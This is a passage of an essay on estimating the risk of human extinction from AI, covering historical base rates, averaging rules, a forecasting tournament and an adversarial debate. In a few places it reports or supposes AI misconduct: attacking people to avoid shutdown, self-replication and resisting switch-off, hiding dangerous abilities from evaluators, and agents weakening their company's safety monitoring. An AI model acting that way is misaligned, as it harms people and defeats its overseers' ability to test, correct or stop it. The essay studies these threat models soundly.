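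An estimate of exactly zero is even worse, because it makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other estimates are. An estimate of 100% has infinite odds and causes the opposite problem. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces zeros and ones with the next most extreme value in the set, which is called winsorizing. This makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on whatever the second-smallest estimate happens to be.

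Forecasters disagree about which average to use. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, partly because taking the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The essay also argues that a single unreliable source can move a geometric mean without limit.

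One reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people correctly put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. Others pointed out that geometric means have been more accurate than arithmetic means for questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Those forecasters were all estimating the same thing, and an extreme answer often meant that somebody knew more. The historical comparisons differ because they rest on different assumptions, not because some people had more information. The 67% for megafauna genera estimates how dangerous AI would be if it resembled the arrival of humans, and the 0.6% for inventions estimates how dangerous it would be if it resembled an ordinary invention. A forecaster who thinks that one of these descriptions is roughly right but doesn't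 know which should take a weighted arithmetic mean, multiplying each rate by the probability of its description and adding the results.

The arithmetic mean is also better for deciding what to do. Suppose two equally credible engineers assess a house that would cost $1 million to replace. One says it has a 10% chance of collapsing this year, and the other says one in a billion. The expected loss is about $50,000 using the arithmetic mean and about $11 using the geometric mean. An owner who spent only $11 on precautions would be ignoring an even chance that the first engineer is right.

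So Freitas-Groff's 3.75% is a better summary of his classes than his 0.032%. But an arithmetic mean depends heavily on the weight given to the worst case. In the invented example, the 67% contributes nearly 17 of the 19.5 percentage points. If its weight drops from 25% to 10% and the other three figures share the rest equally, the mean falls to 10%.

### Where the spread comes from

The estimates differ for at least five reasons, some of which would disappear if people agreed on what they are estimating. As far as possible, each example in this table changes only one choice. Other examples would give larger or smaller gaps.

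| Reason | Example | Lower figure | Higher figure | Would shared definitions remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Large mammal species that died out, or that lost control of their fate | 50% | nearly 100% | Yes |
| Denominator | Prehistoric extinctions as a share of all mammals, or of the heaviest plant-eaters | 4% | 81% | Partly |
| Prior | Risk from the next threatening invention after nine harmless ones, starting from 1% or from 50% | 0.8% | 5% | No |
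| Averaging rule | All of Freitas-Groff's classes, by geometric or arithmetic mean | 0.032% | 3.75% | Mostly |
| What AI resembles | Other alleged extinction threats, or a more capable species | 0.0054% | 6.7% | No |

The choice of outcome is the easiest to settle. Two people who give 5% and 50% may agree about the future if one means only extinction and the other also counts disempowerment. They also need to agree on a period and on their assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that estimates may differ because they rest on different assumptions about misuse, safeguards and the chance of recovery. A forecast that assumes governments will regulate AI strictly doesn't contradict a higher one that assumes they won't.

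Denominators are harder to choose, though sometimes the choice depends only on how the question is worded, as with Freitas-Groff's data on AI incidents. Of the AI companies founded since 1982, 0.03% had a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. Among major AI companies, the share was 11%. If the history of all the companies were rerun at the same rates, there would be a 99% chance of at least one critical incident. These are answers to different questions, so a forecaster who says which question matters can choose between them without further evidence.

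But some denominators depend on a view about AI. The 81% in the table comes from Svenning and colleagues and covers only plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more. Whether humans belong with the heaviest animals or with mammals in general depends on why the heaviest ones died out and whether an AI would have similar reasons to harm people. Dividing by 450 primate species likewise assumes that AI is very unlikely to resemble humans. Agreeing on a denominator would hide disagreements about AI without resolving them.

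Similarly, everyone could adopt the same prior, such as the Jeffreys prior, which gives 5% after nine harmless inventions, but agreeing on a convention would teach them nothing about AI.

Forecasters could probably agree on an averaging rule once they had said whether their numbers are rival descriptions of AI or different people's estimates of the same risk. They should at least report which rule they used, because even the mean and median of one survey can differ a lot. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

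The same survey suggests that asking everyone the same question removes only part of the disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The question left room for interpretation because it combined two outcomes and set no date. But when Kauk put it to 241 AI language models, the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right, but it does show that the wording alone doesn't force people to give widely different answers.

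Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AI resembles. In Freitas-Groff's figures, the class averages for other extinction threats and for displaced species differ by a factor of more than 1,200, even though both are arithmetic means and measure extinction over fifty years. A forecaster who thinks of AI as one more alarming possibility, like a supernova or a bioterrorist attack, will start near the bottom of that range. One who thinks of it as a new and more capable kind of agent will start near the top, or well above it if AI seems closer to humans than to the average ape. The two could agree on every definition and still be this far apart, because they disagree about whether AI will pursue its own goals, how much more capable than people it will become, and whether its developers will be able to control it.

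## What forecasters estimated in a tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether months of argument could narrow such disagreements. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The others were experts on AI or on another threat to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind.

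### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the organizers, describes how the tournament worked. People first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners got cash prizes.

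Rewarding accuracy on the long-range questions was difficult, because a $10 reward in 2100 gives people little reason to try now. The organizers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each participant gave their own probability and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say. If careful thought brings people closer to the truth, the best way to predict a careful group's forecasts is to think carefully yourself. The method depends on choosing the right group. Karger points out that someone asked to predict the answer of a random New Yorker might just say 50%, whatever they believed. The headline results are the participants' own probabilities, which earned no reward for accuracy.

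### The estimates

The organizers spent about six months writing definitions. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
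|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither outcome covers disempowerment. If AI took permanent control and left most people alive, both questions would resolve as "no".

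The groups' estimates also overlapped more than you would expect from their medians. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the typical superforecaster's estimate, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates too close to zero to read on the organizers' graph.

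Before months of debate, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.5% and the experts' was 6%. Afterwards, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less so if participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

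The two groups did agree about natural dangers such as asteroids, putting the chance that these cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that experts aren't simply more alarmed about everything, and notes that natural dangers also have the best historical data. For extinction from nuclear war, which has no precedent, the nuclear experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%.

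### If general AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts answered another survey. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

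These conditional figures are the fairest to compare with the historical rates, which also assume that a superhuman AI exists. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means were 1.0% over the first ten years and 3.75% over the first fifty. The superforecasters' 1% covers at least thirty years, so it is somewhat lower than his averages imply, and the experts' 6% is higher.

The superforecasters' answers don't fit together very well. If general AI by 2070 were the only route to extinction by AI, the rise from 0.225% to 1% would imply a 22.5% chance of it arriving by then. Yet their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which implies a better than even chance by 2070. The two questions defined AI differently, and medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, since the median forecaster may be a different person on each. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the second digit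 of 0.38%.

### How far the forecasters used base rates

The published rationales offer only limited evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% came from history, although superforecasters are known for starting with base rates.

Of the nine teams whose summaries Hadshar quotes, only two use the term "base rate". One thought that the logistics of killing nearly everyone made extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but the quotation doesn't include the events that rate was based on. The other said that a scenario like this has no base rate.

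Most of the argument was about when advanced AI would arrive and how it could kill so many people. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the two million people who live in the Sahara or the about ten thousand who belong to uncontacted peoples. One team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would also have little reason to exterminate. Worried forecasters replied that an AI might kill people as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Others thought it might attack first to avoid being switched off, perhaps with a pathogen or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters also disagreed about whether governments would regulate AI effectively and whether armies would give it control of weapons.

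All of this is inside-view reasoning. The difficulty of reaching remote populations is a good reason to rate extinction as less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. An AI could kill 10% of humanity without reaching those populations, and the experts' median probability for a catastrophe of that size was still almost six times the superforecasters'.

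Several teams did use history in their arguments about timing, noting that earlier predictions of general AI had failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. This is an outside view whose reference class is past forecasts about AI, so it can be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, but not how likely extinction is.

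Some individuals may have started from a base rate without writing it down, and a team's summary wouldn't show that. The agreement about asteroids suggests that both kinds of forecasters used historical frequencies when good ones existed. In the rationales about AI, forecasters mostly debated the details.

### Rival explanations for the spread

The blogger titotal tries to explain why estimates of existential risk vary so much in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In one set of answers, AI experts put the probability of near-term extinction anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

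Part of the explanation is that the available data don't include the kind of event being forecast. For example, titotal extrapolates from the pattern of deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to human extinction and gets a 3 in a billion chance over fifty years. Freitas-Groff's similar extrapolation for bioterrorism, using different data, gave a figure nearly 200,000 times as high. A guess can be this far off because a very small probability has no obvious lower limit, whereas even people who don't know the population of Tanzania can rule out twenty billion.

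Long chains of reasoning add to the problem. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. But the stages weren't independent, and Trump won the nomination. Even when the steps are independent, errors multiply, so a forecaster who overestimates the probability of each of six steps by half will get an answer about 11 times too high.

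People can also overestimate small risks because they don't want to sound overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5%, because 0.01% would sound too certain. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

Forecasts can be affected by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the organizers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant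 only "very unlikely". As of 2024, the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters.

The experts may have had anchors of their own. A commenter on Hadshar's summary notes that the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that many people treated Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it. Such anchors, like the groupthink that titotal also blames, would pull the members of a group together, so they better explain the gap between groups than the wide spread within them.

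The mix of participants may also have skewed the estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think these risks were real, so the superforecasters' median may be too high as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about AI safety are the least concerned. That could be because the arguments for concern are convincing, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

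Some participants blamed the quality of the debate. One complained of a teammate who believed that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and that it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. (The institute later ran a smaller, structured debate partly to test whether better engagement would help.)

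titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. That is fair if someone wants to know whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%. It is less fair to the rankings, which were more stable. Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and both gave AI the largest share when dividing up extra money or researchers among the risks.

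### Which forecasters were more accurate

One way to choose between the groups is to look for signs of skill. The people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts others' forecasts, were much less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24%. But those fifths contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

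Another problem with the reciprocal scores is that anyone who assumes others share their unusual opinion will score poorly, even if the opinion is correct. Karger and colleagues find that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Short-range questions test the forecasters more directly. The answers to 38 of them were known by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. For the AI questions, it gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes.

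| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters did worse on all four AI questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts did worse on these questions because they expected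 faster progress than the superforecasters, as they had with AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But the typical individual didn't beat two very crude outside views, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

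### Fast progress and the risk of catastrophe

The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk, so superforecasters who were wrong about the olympiad aren't necessarily wrong about extinction. Because worried and unworried people had made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, the results could do little to distinguish between them.

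The answers to all four AI questions also depended on the pace of progress in language models, so the forecasters' errors on them are closer to one mistake than to four. Early results tend to reveal underestimates of progress before overestimates, because a forecaster who expects a milestone too late is wrong as soon as it happens, while one who expects it in 2040 can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2040.

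The mistake does affect the part of the estimate that depends on timing. If the superforecasters became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070 but changed nothing else, their survey answers imply that their median for extinction would rise from 0.225% to about 1%. On the same assumption, the experts' median would be 6%, so the ratio between the groups would fall only from about nine to six. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such an AI exists, and a mathematics test score is weak evidence about that. A superforecaster could reasonably raise the 1% too, on the grounds that faster progress leaves less time for safety work, but that is an additional argument.

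A few of the forecasters had a chance to reconsider in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and mostly didn't change their minds. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning could help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The tournament's next questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

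### Measuring skill on rare risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record of resolved questions wouldn't show whose extinction estimates to trust. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

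The second forecaster is worse, but it would be hard to tell from her record. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Her minimum probability, *ε*, is 0.01. Only a share *ε* of the questions have a true probability below this minimum, and on those she loses an amount of order *ε* on average, so her average loss over all questions is of order *ε*², or 0.0001. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes about 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

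They add that the logarithmic rule penalizes mistakes unequally. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. No such rule applied to the tournament's headline figures for 2100, so this can't have inflated them directly, but it could affect the habits forecasters bring with them.

The best reply is that the figure of a hundred million comes mostly from the design of the imaginary test. Nearly all its questions concern events the two forecasters agree on, and because they answer different questions, luck affects them differently. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions and that every true probability is below 1%. The better forecaster then gains about 0.0025 per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, he needs roughly (1.645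 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² questions, or about 1,100, which is a lot but feasible.

Karger proposes studying how people estimate small risks by asking them about rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. A single example isn't enough to draw conclusions from, but thousands could show which ways of asking produce better answers and who tends to exaggerate small risks.

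This answers the claim that overestimates of rare risks are undetectable, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection, that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. They wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. Similarly, someone who is good at estimating deaths from bee stings may be no better than anyone else at forecasting AI, which they think has no reference class. Karger accepts that it is hard to move from forecasting events with base rates to forecasting events without them. He hopes to do it gradually, for example by asking about deaths from lightning fifty years from now, when the old rate will still be relevant but technology may have changed it.

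## A structured debate between worried and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with a much smaller debate, partly to test whether better engagement would bring the two sides together. It paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to argue for eight weeks. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

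### Who took part and what they estimated

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and stood out for the quality of their explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organizers also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to give more than 10%. To find them, the organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

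The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, during which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe very narrowly, as either human extinction or at least a million years with a human population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI that took permanent control but left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

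### Eight weeks of argument

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Concerned participants had mostly said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, so people may be poor judges of what will change their minds.

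One sceptic's first estimate was one in 100 million. During a call, the sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The sceptic multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again, admitting that there was very little logic behind the second change.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The participants weren't unusually stubborn, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, and only about 34% said that someone's beliefs had clearly shifted.

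As in the tournament, the difficulty of killing people in remote places explained little of the gap between the two groups. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Much of the disagreement had little to do with AI itself. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried forecasters started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they expected people to fare badly once AI was much more capable than humans. One side thought of AI roughly as a technology and the other as a new species, and their estimates differ in the direction the historical rates would suggest.

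Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned forecasters thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

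This affected how the two groups calculated the risk. A concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, noticed that sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of catastrophe. The second forecaster gives each step a lower chance of going wrong, 10% rather than 30%, but arrives at a probability of catastrophe about 170 times as high.

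Developers may have to solve several hard problems to make a superhuman AI safe, but a badly behaved AI would also have to overcome several obstacles to kill everyone. Neither list is obviously the right one to use. Multiplying the probabilities can't settle which outcome to treat as the default, because the forecaster chooses the default by deciding what to list.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who has the burden of proof. One suggested that the sceptics could point out that nothing like this had ever happened, whereas the concerned had to explain why the future would be different, which took many steps. Another replied that this was no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters was a very bad sign for this argument. The worry about long arguments is reasonable, but "nothing like this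 has ever happened" is true only of human extinction. Many other species have died out after a more capable one arrived, so a person who accepts that comparison will think the sceptics are the ones predicting an exception.

The concerned were a little inconsistent about history. Several said that base rates are of little use for something as transformative as AI, although the fate of large mammals is itself a base rate. Wesley, one of them, argued more convincingly that different reference classes imply different priors, so nobody should start out extremely confident. This is a good objection to an estimate of one in a million, but it counts equally against near-certainty of doom.

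A sceptic called Blake cited predictions of disaster that had sounded convincing and then failed, including the population bomb, the scare over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. These show that clever people often overestimate danger, but Y2K is a doubtful example because programmers spent years fixing the fault before it could do much damage.

Blake also attacked the species comparison by pointing out that nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach, an argument much like the tournament team's point about raccoons. Blake added that competition for scarce resources has often caused extinctions, but a very intelligent AI could use the abundant energy elsewhere in the universe. Xander, on the concerned side, replied that an AI would have the fewest resources at the start of its expansion, when the Earth's would be most valuable to it. That is a good reply if the AI wants to expand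 quickly, which the two sides disagreed about.

None of this shows that the starting comparison caused the estimates. The organizers chose people who already disagreed and did not randomly assign them to a reference class. Someone who fears AI for other reasons may find the mammoths a more persuasive comparison than Y2K, and a sceptic may find the reverse.

One participant's change of mind does suggest that the comparison had some influence. This person lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%, cutting the odds by about 29%, after seeing evidence that the record of species dying out after humans appeared was less bleak than they had thought. But this is a single case, and testing the influence properly would require showing different comparisons to randomly chosen forecasters and checking whether their answers differed.

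### How much of the gap is about timing

The two sides were much closer about the distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
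| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly. The concerned expected any bad outcome to come this century, while the sceptics spread the danger over a thousand years. For these outcomes, the gap between the groups was about 27 percentage points before 2100 but only ten over the whole period, so roughly three-fifths of the gap before 2100 came from disagreement about timing.

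Applying that fraction to extinction would be a mistake. On the narrow definition, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the definition while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio to less than five, and extending the deadline by centuries reduces it further to 1.3. In relative terms, most of the agreement comes from counting milder harms. The organizers didn't ask separately about extinction after 2100, so it is unclear whether the sceptics expected extinction to come later or mostly expected something less severe.

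Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics expected it to spread slowly. Some thought that many important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, or that robots would lag far behind software. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

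The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, although three sceptics said "never". Most of the sceptics therefore seem to have accepted that AI would eventually have roughly the power over people that people have over animals, which is close to the standard by which gorillas count as disempowered. They thought this would take centuries and needn't kill anyone, and some participants didn't regard it as a bad outcome.

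### Questions that might change minds by 2030

Participants and organizers suggested about 250 events that could change people's estimates, and turned the best into precise questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The table gives the median estimates for some of the most revealing questions.

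| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
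| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

Each side would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if leading safety researchers became much less worried. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, while concerned forecasters also cared about theoretical progress.

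The question about evaluators did most to bring the sides together. It asks whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find that the most advanced models can do all three things outside a controlled setting. The effect for a typical pair shows why it still closes only about 5% of the gap:

- The sceptic starts at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.
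- If evaluators find the abilities, the estimates become 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30 points.
- If they don't, the estimates become 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.
- The sceptic gives a 15% chance of a "yes" and the concerned participant 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds.

Weighting by that 22% gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The 5% reduction is slightly larger because it comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) Most of the convergence would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried after nothing happened.

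A small expected change is almost unavoidable. People with consistent beliefs can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average, so a sceptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%. Even so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators did find these abilities.

Some participants would even revise their forecasts in opposite directions. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower their forecast from 60% to 3% after a "yes", reasoning that a hostile AI with such abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so one that did was probably safe. Participants also disagreed about what extremely fast economic growth by 2070 would imply, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some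 thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control it.

With only 11 people on each side, the exact ranking of most questions is unreliable. The answers could also depend on how long people thought. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

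### Where the questions stood in late 2026

The evaluators' question runs until the end of 2030, but there is already evidence on parts of it. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions as permission. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though the network had no active defenders. These abilities would help a model avoid shutdown and gather resources. The question requires a model to copy itself, support itself and survive attempts to switch it off in the real world, which neither case shows.

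The mathematics question looks settled. The list included the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics until a proof was found with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned forecasters had, but neither side had expected it to change their estimates of the risk much, so it is poor evidence for either view.

The question about safety researchers is still open. One of the five is Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover needn't be an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense, but his estimate doesn't seem to have halved.

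## Whether base rates limit what one can believe about AI risk

The two sides in that debate drew opposite lessons from much the same history, which raises the question of whether history should count at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think history can't justify any probability that a government should act on. Yudkowsky thinks base rates work only when the new case closely resembles the old ones. Freitas-Groff thinks even loose comparisons limit what a reasonable person can believe.

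### Numbers that a government could defend

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who bets on a horse needn't explain why, but a government that bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction should be able to tell the people who lose access where the 10% came from.

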